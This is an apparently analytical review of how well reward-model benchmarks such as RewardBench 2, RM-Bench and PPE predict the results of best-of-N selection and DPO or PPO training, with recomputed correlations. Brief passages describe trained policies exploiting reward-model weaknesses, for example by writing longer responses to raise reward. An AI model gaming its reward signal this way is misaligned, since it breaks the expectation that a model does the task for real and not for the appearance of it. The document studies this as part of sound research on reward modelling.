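Picking the one right response out of four, as in RewardBench 2, is almost the same task as picking a right response out of 16, though the prompts and the mix of responses differ. A benchmark that failed to predict best-of-N would therefore measure very little. How well the skill carries over to new material matters more, and RewardBench 2 has the most convincing test of this. Malik and colleagues checked its prompts against twenty common evaluations, so shared prompts are unlikely to explain the 0.87.

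RM-Bench's test is much weaker in this respect. Liu and colleagues had reward models choose among Tulu 2 13B's answers to HumanEval and MATH problems. RM-Bench's own problems come from MATH and from HumanEvalPack, an extension of HumanEval, so leaked problems could inflate both scores. The two tests differ mainly in which model wrote the answers, GPT-4o for the benchmark and Tulu for the selection test.

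Liu and colleagues measured the gain over greedy decoding, in which the policy always takes the most likely next token. This baseline is demanding because randomly sampled answers are often worse than the greedy one, so a poor reward model can score below it. They report that the gain rises with the RM-Bench score for both code and maths. In the text, they don't give a correlation coefficient or state how many responses the reward models chose from, so we can't compare the strength of this link with the 0.87.

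RMB has a subtler overlap with Arena-Hard, because GPT-4 labelled RMB's responses and a version of GPT-4 normally judges Arena-Hard. A reward model that shares GPT-4's preferences could score higher on RMB and also select responses that score higher on Arena-Hard. This doesn't apply to MixEval, which grades responses against known answers.

### Weak policies leave more to predict

Malik and colleagues used an early version of Tulu 3 because the other models they tried were too good for the experiment. The finished Tulu 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct got so many of the 16 responses right that the reward model's choice made little difference. With these models, the downstream tests also stopped correlating with each other, which suggests that the remaining differences between reward models were largely noise.

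Simple arithmetic shows the effect. If each response to a prompt is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, a random pick is right with probability $p$ and a perfect pick from 16 with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^{16}.$$

At $p = 0.5$, a random pick is right half the time and a perfect pick almost always, so the accuracies of reward models that are better than chance can spread over 50 points. At $p = 0.95$, the range is only five points. The same noise then makes up a much larger share of the differences between reward models, so their accuracies correlate less with benchmark scores even if the benchmark is as good as before.

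Zhou and colleagues had the same problem and chose different policies for tests of different difficulty, because a mismatch could make the responses indistinguishable. When they pooled responses from large models, the reward models tended to give higher scores to one particular model's responses, which made the results unreliable. They therefore pooled responses only from small models of similar ability.

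The three policies that Malik and colleagues rejected are small models from 2024, and almost any policy a developer would deploy in 2026 is stronger. On these seven evaluations, the choice of reward model would therefore matter less than it did in the experiment, leaving less variation for RewardBench 2 to predict. Harder tasks would restore the differences between reward models. On problems that a policy solves only once in 100 attempts, perfect selection from 16 responses would raise its accuracy from 1% to 15%. But the reward model would then have to recognise a rare correct solution to a problem that may be too hard for the language model it was built on. The 0.87 correlation was measured on easier tasks, so it is little evidence of how well RewardBench 2 predicts that ability.

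### How bad reward models raise the correlation

A wide spread of scores raises this correlation, as it does the one between the two versions of RewardBench. Suppose that best-of-N quality rises in a straight line with the benchmark score, plus noise of constant size. With $\sigma$ for the spread of the benchmark scores, $k$ for the slope of the line and $\varepsilon$ for the spread of the noise,

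$$r = \frac{k\sigma}{\sqrt{k^2\sigma^2 + \varepsilon^2}}.$$

If $r$ is 0.87 and the spread of the scores is cut in half, $r$ falls to 0.66. At a quarter of the spread it is 0.40, even though the benchmark and the reward models are just as reliable as before. Malik and colleagues deliberately used reward models with a wide range of scores, whereas a developer usually chooses among good ones. The 21 leading models in their results score between 72.5 and 84.1.

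The published scores allow a smaller check, because the paper gives the best-of-16 average and five benchmark scores for each of the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues also used in PPO. Three of these models were trained on flipped labels. The worst of the three scores 6.1 on RewardBench 2, and the responses it picks average 20.8 downstream. The downstream averages of the other 14 models range only from 48.0 to 56.4.

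| Benchmark | Correlation, all 17 | Correlation, 14 without flipped labels | Pairs of the 14 in the right order (of 91) | Best-of-16 average of the top-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 69 | 56.4 |
| RewardBench | 0.95 | 0.43 | 66 | 54.7 |
| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.81 | 69 | 55.7 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.96 | 0.85 | 70 | 56.4 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.99 | 0.88 | 75 | 53.6 and 54.7 (tie) |

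(The correlations and pair counts are calculated from the published scores. Tied pairs don't count as correct.)

Among the 14 models that were not sabotaged, RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-N selection better than the original RewardBench, by 0.65 to 0.43. Adding the three sabotaged models makes every benchmark look excellent and puts the original ahead of RewardBench 2, but a benchmark can get such a high number just by giving those three models low scores.

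Most of that lead comes from two reward models that Malik and colleagues trained on Skywork's preference data alone. These rank fourth and fifth of the 14 on the original RewardBench and sixth and seventh on RewardBench 2, but twelfth and thirteenth at picking responses. Without them as well, the correlation is 0.86 for RewardBench 2 and 0.80 for the original. Counting pairs also gives a much smaller difference, since RewardBench 2 puts only three more pairs in the right order than the original does. Six of the 14 models share a base model and a dataset and differ only in details of training, so the models are not independent. Fourteen such models are too few to show which benchmark predicts best-of-N better.

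The two Skywork models show how an overall score can mislead. The better one scores 93.7 on Focus and 62.9 on Factuality, while the best reward model with the same base but Tulu's preference data scores 71.3 and 74.3. Skywork's data helped most on Focus, which is weakly linked to the downstream tests, and hurt on Factuality, which has the strongest link. The overall score weights both equally. For best-of-N on tasks like these seven, the Factuality and Math scores are probably a better guide than the average.

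PPE's human votes have the highest correlation, which is surprising because most of the seven evaluations have checkable answers, and votes might be expected to predict mainly what people like. Yet the two models that tie for first place on votes are worse at picking responses than the top model on either RewardBench 2 or PPE's correctness set. A benchmark can rank a group of models well overall and still fail to identify the best one, which is the one a developer wants. With so few models, both results depend on one or two scores.

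Comparing just two good reward models by benchmark score is even less certain. In Wu and colleagues' best-of-64 test, the judge preferred the responses chosen by the reward model with the lower RewardBench accuracy. By the formula for correct choices, a correlation of 0.43 means the benchmark should identify the better model in 64% of such comparisons.

Even so, the choice of reward model matters for best-of-N. The downstream average is 8.4 points higher with the best of the 14 reward models than with the worst, and the top scorer on each of the five benchmarks is within three points of the best. The three that pick the best responses are all built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and they gave the worst results of the 14 when Malik and colleagues used them for PPO.

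## Tests on trained policies: PPE's human votes and RM-Bench's PPO models

Best-of-N selection can't show what a policy learns from a reward model's mistakes. Frick and colleagues trained nine policies with DPO and had Chatbot Arena users vote on their responses. Liu and colleagues compared RM-Bench scores with the performance of four policies trained with PPO. Both groups report that their benchmark predicted the results better than RewardBench did, but both tested very few policies.

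### From 16 responses to one training pair

Frick and colleagues picked nine general-purpose reward models that were popular, fairly new and high-scoring on RewardBench, expecting these to be the hardest to tell apart. They could not afford to test more. They used each one to train the same policy, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Of the 8,000 training prompts, 7,000 came from Chatbot Arena, 500 from MMLU-Pro and 500 from the training split of MATH. None of the MMLU-Pro or MATH prompts appear in PPE.

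The policy answered each prompt 16 times, with randomly varied sampling settings so that the answers would differ. Each reward model scored all 16 answers, and the one it scored highest became the chosen response. For the rejected response, Frick and colleagues drew a random rank for each prompt and used it for all nine reward models. If they drew 7, each reward model's rejected response was the answer it ranked seventh. The nine training sets therefore differ only because the reward models rank the answers differently.

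PPE then used DPO to train a separate copy of the policy on each set, with identical settings. DPO uses only the order of the two responses, so preferring one by 0.01 points has the same effect as preferring it by 10. If a reward model ranked answers at random, its pairs would show no consistent preference, and training on them should leave the policy roughly unchanged. The original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is therefore a natural baseline.

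### Twelve thousand votes

The nine policies ran on Chatbot Arena from 10 to 16 September 2024, together with three unchanged Llama models, and met only each other. Users saw the models' names after voting, and the nine policies had uninformative numbered labels. The 12,190 votes come to about 2,000 per model. (The paper's text mentions 13 models, but its results list 12, which also fits the number of votes per model.)

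Frick and colleagues converted the votes into Arena scores with the Bradley-Terry model. On Chatbot Arena's usual scale, a 400-point lead gives a model ten-to-one odds of winning a vote against the lower-scoring model. They also calculated a second set of scores that corrects for length and Markdown.

| Reward model used in training | Arena score | 95% interval | Arena score with style control | Accuracy on PPE's human votes | Accuracy on PPE's correctness pairs |
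|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 1209 | 66.6% | 69% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 1203 | 64.6% | 62% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 1201 | 62.1% | 60% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 1197 | 59.1% | 64% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 1185 | 60.6% | 61% |
| None (unchanged policy) | 1178 | 1168–1187 | 1177 | – | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 1171 | 62.4% | 61% |
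| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 1170 | 56.6% | 56% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 1170 | 61.0% | 63% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 1170 | 59.3% | 61% |

The best and worst policies are 44 points apart, so users would prefer the best one to the worst about 56% of the time. That gap is nearly as large as the 50 points between the unchanged Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which scored 1228, and the unchanged 8B model. Training with Athene-RM-70B closed 38 of those 50 points.

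Four of the nine policies scored two to six points below the unchanged model. Their intervals overlap with the unchanged model's, so there is no good evidence that training made them worse. There is also no sign that it helped, though the four reward models used to train them had all done well on RewardBench. Only the top four policies have intervals entirely above the unchanged model's.

Style, meaning length and Markdown, accounts for a small part of the gains in human votes. Controlling for it shrinks the Athene-RM-70B policy's lead over the unchanged model from 38 points to 32 and barely changes the order of the policies.

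The reward model's size did not predict the policy's score. The policy trained with Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters, scored lowest. The policy trained with InternLM2-7B-Reward scored 31 points higher than the one trained with the 20B version. Neither half of PPE clearly shows this gap. The 7B model is one point ahead on human votes, and the 20B model is about three points ahead on correctness.

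### What predicted the votes

Frick and colleagues correlated each of PPE's metrics with the Arena scores. Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor, with a headline Pearson correlation of 0.77. Among the five correctness benchmarks, MATH predicted the scores best. The area under the ROC curve tended to predict better than the other correctness metrics, even on benchmarks where those metrics showed no relation to the scores.

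Metrics from the best-of-N curves, such as the maximum and end scores, were less useful. Frick and colleagues suspect that over-optimisation matters less in DPO because the training responses are fixed. They think these metrics could be more useful to developers whose algorithms carry a higher risk of over-optimisation.

PPE's human votes compare 20 chat models, so a reward model's judgements also imply a ranking of those models, which can be compared with the users' ranking. Agreement between the two rankings had almost no relation to the quality of the trained policy. Of the nine reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed most with the users' ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but had the lowest accuracy on individual votes. OffsetBias agreed least, with a correlation of 0.69, but produced a policy 27 points better than Skywork's.

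A reward model can rank chat models correctly while misjudging many individual comparisons, because each chat model appears in about 1,600 comparisons and the errors largely cancel out. In DPO, each of those errors would become a training pair. Frick and colleagues give a similar explanation, that accuracy is a finer measure because it scores each pair separately.

The origin of the 0.77 is hard to pin down. The published accuracy figures give somewhat different correlations with the Arena scores:

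| PPE metric | All nine reward models | Without the two Athene models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on human votes, all prompts | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Accuracy on human votes, coding prompts | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy on correctness pairs, average of five benchmarks | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Accuracy on correctness pairs, MATH only | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Agreement with users' ranking of 20 chat models | -0.05 | -0.62 |

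The evidence for preferring human votes to checked answers is weaker than the headline result suggests. On these figures, MATH alone predicts about as well as the full set of human votes. Human votes still beat the average of the correctness benchmarks, partly because GPQA and IFEval each correlate at only about 0.15.

### The weakest category

PPE divides its human votes into categories such as hard prompts, coding and maths. Frick and colleagues took six of these and rescaled the scores so that each category had the same average and spread. They then combined each reward model's category scores into a single score in several ways, ranging from using only its weakest category to using only its strongest. Giving more weight to weak categories raised the correlation with the Arena scores for every metric but one. The correlation for accuracy peaked at 0.80.

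Their explanation is that a policy can exploit any weakness in the reward model during training. Suppose a reward model scores maths answers accurately but scores confident wrong code above correct code with a plain explanation. The pairs from coding prompts then train the policy to write confident wrong code, and good pairs from maths prompts do little to correct that. The reward model's average accuracy across categories hides this weakness because its maths results raise the average.

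Nemotron and OffsetBias fit this account. Their overall accuracy on human votes is nearly equal, at 59.3% and 59.1%. Nemotron's accuracy is less even, at 61.9% on instruction-following prompts but under 58% on coding, while OffsetBias stays between 58.6% and 60.2% in all six categories. The policy trained with OffsetBias scored 28 points higher than the one trained with Nemotron.

I'd be inclined to believe the mechanism for PPO more readily than for DPO.

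The responses in this experiment were fixed before training began, so the policy could not search for new weaknesses in the reward model. The only search was the reward model's choice among 16 answers. The gain from 0.77 to 0.80 is far too small to mean much with nine reward models, although the published accuracy figures show a gain in the same direction (0.71 for the average of the six categories, 0.76 for the weakest).

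### How much nine reward models can show

A standard way to put an interval around a correlation is the Fisher transform, which converts $r$ into a quantity with a roughly normal error:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}.$$

For $r = 0.77$ and $n = 9$, $z$ is 1.02 with a standard error of 0.41. The 95% interval for $z$ is 0.22 to 1.82, which corresponds to a correlation between 0.22 and 0.95. By the formula for correct choices in the previous section, a benchmark at the bottom of that range would pick the better of two reward models 57% of the time, and one at the top would do so 90% of the time. The calculation treats the nine reward models as independent, but six of them form three pairs, each from a single developer.

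More votes would hardly narrow this interval. Each Arena score has a standard error of about five points, while the nine policies' scores have a standard deviation of 17, so voting noise makes up less than a tenth of the variance. More reward models would help more, as would repeated training runs to show how much a policy's score varies by chance.

Searching for the best metric adds to the uncertainty. The paper's two main charts cover seven metrics in seven categories of human votes and five metrics on five correctness benchmarks, which makes at least 74 correlations with the same nine outcomes. If all 74 measures were independent of each other and unrelated to the outcomes, the best would still typically reach a correlation of about 0.75. PPE's metrics overlap heavily, so this overstates the problem. With the equivalent of ten independent measures, the best would typically reach about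 0.54. The concern is weaker for accuracy, because it is the metric anyone would have tried first.

The results also depend heavily on the two Athene models, which rank first and second both on human votes and in the Arena scores. Accuracy on human votes puts 27 of the 35 untied pairs of policies in the right order, but 15 of those 27 involve an Athene model. Among the other seven reward models, it gets 12 of 20 pairs right, not much better than chance. Leaving out the two best performers always narrows the range and tends to lower a correlation, so the 0.28 in the table isn't a fair estimate of PPE's value, but it does mean there is little evidence that PPE can rank the other seven.

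Four of the seven people credited with Athene-70B in PPE's reference list are also PPE authors. An account named evan-nexusflow uploaded the first files to the Hugging Face page for Nexusflow's *Athene-RM-70B*. The votes were blind, so the overlap can't have influenced them. But people who build both a reward model and a benchmark may use the same data or the same idea of a good answer for both, so a correlation that depends on their own two models needs to be confirmed with other people's models.

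Human votes are also used both to score the reward models and to judge the trained policies. If Chatbot Arena users have a peculiar taste, a reward model that shares it does well on both measures. The length-only baseline agrees with more of the votes than three of the nine reward models do, but Frick and colleagues didn't train a policy with it. Doing so would have taken little extra work, and a poor result would have exposed a weakness in the best predictor, accuracy on human votes.

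Correcting for style weakened the human-vote correlations only slightly, so shared preferences about length and Markdown explain little of the result. Voters could still share other preferences, such as for a friendly tone.

Frick and colleagues describe the result as specific to one base model and one training algorithm. They note that PPO may cause more over-optimisation or require different properties in a reward model, and they ask for tests with other RLHF methods.

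### RewardBench's negative correlation

The claim that RewardBench scores are negatively related to downstream performance among top models comes from the same experiment. It is weaker evidence against RewardBench than it seems, because Frick and colleagues chose the nine reward models for their high RewardBench scores, which left little variation in those scores to correlate with downstream performance. They did not select on PPE scores, so PPE had an easier test.

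A negative correlation is also unremarkable in such a small sample. If RewardBench scores were unrelated to policy quality, half of all experiments like this one would produce one. The negative relation could be real if developers at the top of the leaderboard had tuned their models to the benchmark at the expense of general quality, but the experiment can't distinguish that from chance. It does show that a high RewardBench score didn't guarantee a useful reward model, since four of the nine reward models gave no visible improvement.

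### RM-Bench and four PPO policies

Liu and colleagues tested RM-Bench on policies trained with PPO, an algorithm that PPE's experiment did not use. They took four reward models, and the policy trained with each, from the existing Tulu 2.5 series. The reward models were trained on different preference datasets: HH-RLHF, StackExchange, Nectar and Chatbot Arena votes from 2023. Each dataset was cut to 60,000 examples, and all four policies started from Tulu 2 13B and used the same PPO settings.

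These reward models were weak. Elsewhere in the paper, Tulu 2.5 classifiers trained on the same four datasets average between 52.2% and 60.1% on RM-Bench, where guessing gives 50%. Every reward model in the published top 20 scores above 62%. Unlike PPE's test, which compares good reward models, this one therefore compares poor models with mediocre ones.

Liu and colleagues first tested whether a reward model that is less swayed by style produces a policy that relies less on style. They ran the four policies on Arena-Hard with and without a correction for length and Markdown, and calculated a style-control score from the relative change. They describe this change as a drop but treat higher values as better, so presumably a smaller drop gives a higher score. The score rose with the reward model's hard accuracy in RM-Bench's chat domain.

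A similar test on AlpacaEval used only length. It compared how much a policy's win rate improved under length control with the reward model's accuracy on pairs with a concise right answer and a detailed wrong one. Again the two rose together. Both results make sense, since each test compares a specific bias in the reward model with the same bias in the policy. But with only four policies, even a perfect ordering would occur by chance once in 24 times, and the second test isn't independent because it reuses the same policies.

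### A correlation of 0.55

The broader test covers maths, code and safety, with two downstream benchmarks for each:

| Tasks | Downstream benchmarks | RM-Bench score used as predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard | Hard accuracy |
| Code | HumanEval+, MBPP+ | Normal accuracy |
| Safety | ToxiGen, XSTest | Hard accuracy |

Liu and colleagues measured each policy's results relative to those of Tulu 2 13B before PPO and standardised the reward models' RM-Bench scores. The Pearson correlation between the two was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) when they repeated the analysis with RewardBench scores. They call the RM-Bench correlation moderate where they report it, but strong in the abstract and conclusion.

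Both p-values are consistent with a sample of 12 points, one for each pairing of four reward models with three groups of tasks. On that assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about -0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from -0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench. These intervals overlap too much to establish that RM-Bench is the better predictor. They are also too narrow, because the 12 points come from only four policies, and a policy that PPO has damaged may do badly on all three groups of tasks. If only the four policies counted as independent, a correlation of 0.55 would have a p-value of about 0.45.

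The choice of predictor also leaves some room for luck. Liu and colleagues use normal accuracy for code, arguing that models nearly always write code in the same Markdown style, so a mismatch in style matters less. That is reasonable, but choosing one of three difficulty levels for each of three task groups allows 27 combinations. Some prompts also overlap, since RM-Bench draws on XSTest and HumanEval.

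Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation may not hold for other base models, algorithms or settings. They say that Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was trained with a mix of PPO and DPO, and that the reward model is only one of many things that affect the result.

### RM-Bench scores against PPE's policies

Five of the reward models in PPE's experiment also appear in RM-Bench's published top 20, so RM-Bench's scores can be roughly checked against PPE's outcomes.

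| Reward model | RM-Bench average | RM-Bench hard accuracy | PPE accuracy on human votes | Arena score of the DPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 | 46.6 | 62.4 | 1176 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 69.5 | 56.1 | 59.3 | 1172 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 69.0 | 50.2 | 59.1 | 1200 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 68.3 | 50.7 | 61.0 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 67.1 | 45.1 | 62.1 | 1204 |

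The reward model with the lowest RM-Bench average produced the best of these five policies. The correlation with the Arena scores is about -0.6 for the RM-Bench average and -0.55 for hard accuracy. With only five policies, neither correlation is close to significant, and the RM-Bench averages span only three points. Still, both correlations are negative, and Frick and colleagues criticized RewardBench for a negative correlation. PPE's own accuracy on human votes has a correlation of about 0.02 with the same Arena scores, so neither benchmark would have helped a developer choose among the five in 2024.

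## RewardBench 2's PPO runs and the match between reward model and policy

In a larger test, Malik and colleagues trained 17 policies with PPO, each with a different reward model. The three Llama-based reward models that did best in best-of-N sampling also had the highest RewardBench 2 scores, but using them in PPO raised the policy's average score by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. Several reward models with much lower RewardBench 2 scores raised it by about six. The gain seems to depend on whether the reward model and the policy come from the same line of models.

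### Seventeen runs from one starting point

Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which was also the policy in the best-of-N test. The PPO prompts came from the Tulu 3 preference mixture, about 270,000 comparisons that GPT-4o had labeled. All but two of the reward models were trained on this mixture, so their training data included prompts of this kind and some of Tulu 3 8B SFT's responses. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.05, following Ivison and colleagues.

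All 17 reward models share the policy's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, because PPO is complicated to implement when the tokenizers differ. This requirement ruled out reward models built on Qwen.

The policy averaged 54.1 on nine evaluations before training. Tulu 3 8B DPO, which learned from the same preference data without a separate reward model, averages 60.3. For each PPO run, Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate checkpoint. This slightly inflates every run's score and can hide over-optimisation, because a policy that peaks early and then gets worse is still scored at its peak.

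| Group | Base of the reward model | Preference data | Learning rate, passes | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage | Tulu 8B RL | Tulu and Skywork | 1×10⁻⁶, 2 | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 3×10⁻⁶, 1 | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| | Tulu 8B RL | Tulu and Skywork | 1×10⁻⁶, 1 | 64.9 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 3×10⁻⁶, 1 | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
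| | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 1×10⁻⁶, 2 | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 1×10⁻⁶, 3 | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 3×10⁻⁶, 1 | 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 2×10⁻⁵, 1 | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 2×10⁻⁵, 3 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Same lineage, flipped labels | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 2×10⁻⁵, 1 | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 1×10⁻⁶, 1 | 22.1 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
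| | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 3×10⁻⁶, 1 | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Other lineage or other prompts | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 3×10⁻⁶, 1 | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 3×10⁻⁶, 1 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 3×10⁻⁶, 1 | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| | Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 3×10⁻⁶, 2 | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| | Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 3×10⁻⁶, 1 | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

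(The best-of-16 average covers seven evaluations and the PPO average nine, so the two columns are not on the same scale.)

### The plateau

The nine reward models in the first group span almost 19 points on RewardBench 2, but their policies all score between 59.5 and 60.7. The scores of Ivison and colleagues' four policies were just as close together. The best policy in the table came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score of the nine.

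Differences this small may be mostly chance. Two of the nine reward models have the same base, data, learning rate and number of passes, and presumably differ only in their random seed. Their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3. Two of the Llama-based reward models also share all their listed settings, and their policies scored 54.5 and 55.8. Training a reward model again with the same settings therefore changed the policy's score by 0.8 points in one case and 1.3 in the other. That is about as much as the whole spread among the nine, so no benchmark could reliably predict the order of the nine.

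Very low scores on RewardBench 2 did identify reward models that failed to improve the policy. Training with the reward model that scored 6.1, far below chance, lowered the policy's score by 16 points, and training with the one that scored 22.1 left it unchanged. The third sabotaged model, which scored 41.4, still raised the policy's score by 2.3 points. It scores 67.9 on the original RewardBench, well above chance, so probably only some of its labels were wrong. In this setup, a threshold somewhere between 41 and 50 on RewardBench 2 could have screened out bad reward models, but the benchmark couldn't have ranked the good ones.

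It is less clear why the nine policies perform at the same level. The preference data may set the limit, because DPO reached about the same level with the same data. The evaluations could also be responsible, since an average of nine tests can include skills that preference training hardly changes. Choosing the best checkpoint also removes some of the damage that a weaker reward model might do late in training. Any of these explanations would make the plateau specific to this experiment rather than a general property of PPO.

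Some later results suggest that the plateau isn't universal. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used the same RLHF recipe to train a 7B policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest reward model produced the best score on Arena-Hard with style control, and about 3% higher accuracy than the smallest on AIME25, a competition maths test. With the 7B reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer responses. RewardBench scores broadly followed the reward models' quality, but a higher score didn't always mean a better Arena-Hard result.

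The results in *R-Align* (2026) look more like the plateau. The paper compares generative reward models whose accuracy on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, is between 73% and 76%. Accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies. A three-point range is too narrow for accuracy to predict much, but developers often have to choose between reward models that close in accuracy.

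### What a different lineage costs

A few comparisons in the table vary only the base model or only the data. All the reward models below were trained for one epoch at a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁶.

| Preference data | PPO with Tulu-based reward models | PPO with Llama-based reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 59.5 and 60.3 | 56.4 |
| Tulu and Skywork | 60.4 | 54.5 and 55.8 |
| Skywork | 58.5 | – |

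A Llama base lowers the result by about 3.5 points with Tulu data and by about five points with both datasets. Both gaps are well above the differences of 0.8 and 1.3 points between repeated recipes.

The data has a smaller effect. Replacing Tulu's preference data with Skywork's lowers the score by about 1.4 points, which could be mostly noise. However, the other Skywork-only model, trained for two passes, scored even lower, at 57.0. Malik and colleagues attribute the loss to the reward model's training prompts, which differ from the PPO prompts. But Skywork's dataset is also less than a third the size of Tulu's and has different responses, so the prompts may not be the cause.

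"Lineage" here covers only the policy and models trained from it. Two of the nine good reward models use Tulu 8B RL, which was trained from the policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, and they work as well as those built directly on the policy. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was not close enough to the policy to work as well, although both come from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training.

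Malik and colleagues call the same-lineage reward models "on policy" and believe they are the first to identify this factor. *It Takes Two* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) had already described the broader problem, reporting that separate improvements to the reward model and the policy eventually stop improving RLHF results. It found a 35% mismatch between the reward model's scores for the policy's responses and human preferences. Its remedy was to filter the training data, whereas the new experiment points to the reward model's base.

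### Why the cousins fail

In the best-of-16 results, the three Llama-based reward models were the best of all 17 at choosing among responses from this Tulu policy, which suggests that they can judge Tulu's writing. If their judgement fails, it probably does so after PPO has changed what the policy writes.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) attributes such failures to the policy's drift away from the reward model's training data. This may well explain the Skywork-only models, whose training data didn't include the Tulu mixture. It doesn't explain the Llama-based reward model trained only on the Tulu mixture, because its Tulu-based counterparts were trained on the same data and ended 3.5 points higher. Unless that run was unlucky, something about the base model must matter.

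One possible explanation is that reward models slightly prefer text from their own lineage. A Llama-based reward model could push the policy towards Llama's way of writing, while a Tulu-based one would leave the policy closer to its original style. The preference is small on fixed responses, but PPO can accumulate small, consistent differences over many updates. Nobody has tested whether this happened in these runs.

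The scale of the scores is another possible explanation, since larger scores weaken the KL penalty. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a lower penalty weight of 0.0325, and the gap remained. Lowering the weight this much is equivalent to multiplying every score by about 1.5, so the check covers a modest scale difference in one direction, but not, for example, scores that are already three times too large. The spread of scores across the policy's responses to a single prompt could also matter.

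Theoretical work supports the idea that a reward model's usefulness depends on the policy it trains. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO, in a simplified setting with a single prompt. They prove that wrong scores have a negligible effect on training when the initial policy is very unlikely to write the responses being scored. The errors that affect training can therefore differ between two policies that use the same reward model, but an accuracy score counts all errors equally. This makes it plausible that results depend on how the reward model and policy are paired, but it doesn't predict that cousins should do worse.

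The PPO runs used only one policy, so they can't establish that a mismatch is the problem. Llama-based reward models might be worse for PPO whatever the policy. To distinguish these explanations, one would also have to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with both kinds of reward model and see whether the Llama-based ones produced better policies.

### A correlation that changes sign

Whether RewardBench 2 predicts these PPO results depends on which reward models are included. The figures below are calculated from the published scores. The last column gives the PPO result a developer would get by picking the top-scoring reward model from the 14 that had no flipped labels.

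| Benchmark | Correlation with PPO, all 17 | 14 without flipped labels | Nine good same-lineage models | PPO result of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.72 | -0.72 | -0.26 | 54.5 |
| RewardBench | 0.81 | -0.81 | -0.10 | 56.4 |
| RM-Bench | 0.85 | -0.72 | -0.32 | 55.8 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.78 | -0.72 | -0.44 | 54.5 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.89 | -0.29 | 0.12 | 59.5 and 56.4 (tie) |

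Removing three reward models turns a correlation of 0.72 into one of -0.72. With two groups of models, the sum in the numerator of the Pearson correlation splits into a part from within the groups and a part from the difference between their averages:

$$\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b) = \sum_g \sum_{i \in g} (a_i - \bar a_g)(b_i - \bar b_g) + \sum_g n_g (\bar a_g - \bar a)(\bar b_g - \bar b).$$

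The nine good same-lineage reward models average 60.6 on RewardBench 2 and 60.1 after PPO, while the five mismatched ones average 69.4 and 56.4. If we multiply each model's deviation from the 14-model average on RewardBench 2 by its deviation from the average after PPO, the products add up to -123.8. The difference between the two groups' averages accounts for -102.4 of this. The rest comes from variation within the groups, with -4.8 from the nine and -16.6 from the five.

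So over four fifths of the negative relation arises because the mismatched reward models score higher on the benchmark and train worse policies. This doesn't mean that better judgement harms a policy. The positive correlation over all 17 reward models comes mainly from the sabotaged ones, as it did for best-of-N. Both numbers depend on how many models of each kind the researchers included.

For a developer who has already settled on a lineage, the most relevant figure is the correlation of -0.26 within the nine models. With so few models, it is far from significant. Even if it were real, a reward model scoring ten points higher on RewardBench 2 would go with a policy scoring less than 0.2 points lower after PPO, a difference too small to notice.

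The last column shows how much the mismatch could hurt results in practice. Picking one of the 14 at random would give 58.8 on average. The model that scores highest on both RewardBench 2 and PPE's correctness set gives 54.5, the worst of the 14, and the top scorers on RM-Bench and the original RewardBench also give results well below average. Human votes look less bad, mostly because they barely separate the two groups, whose average scores differ by less than half a point.

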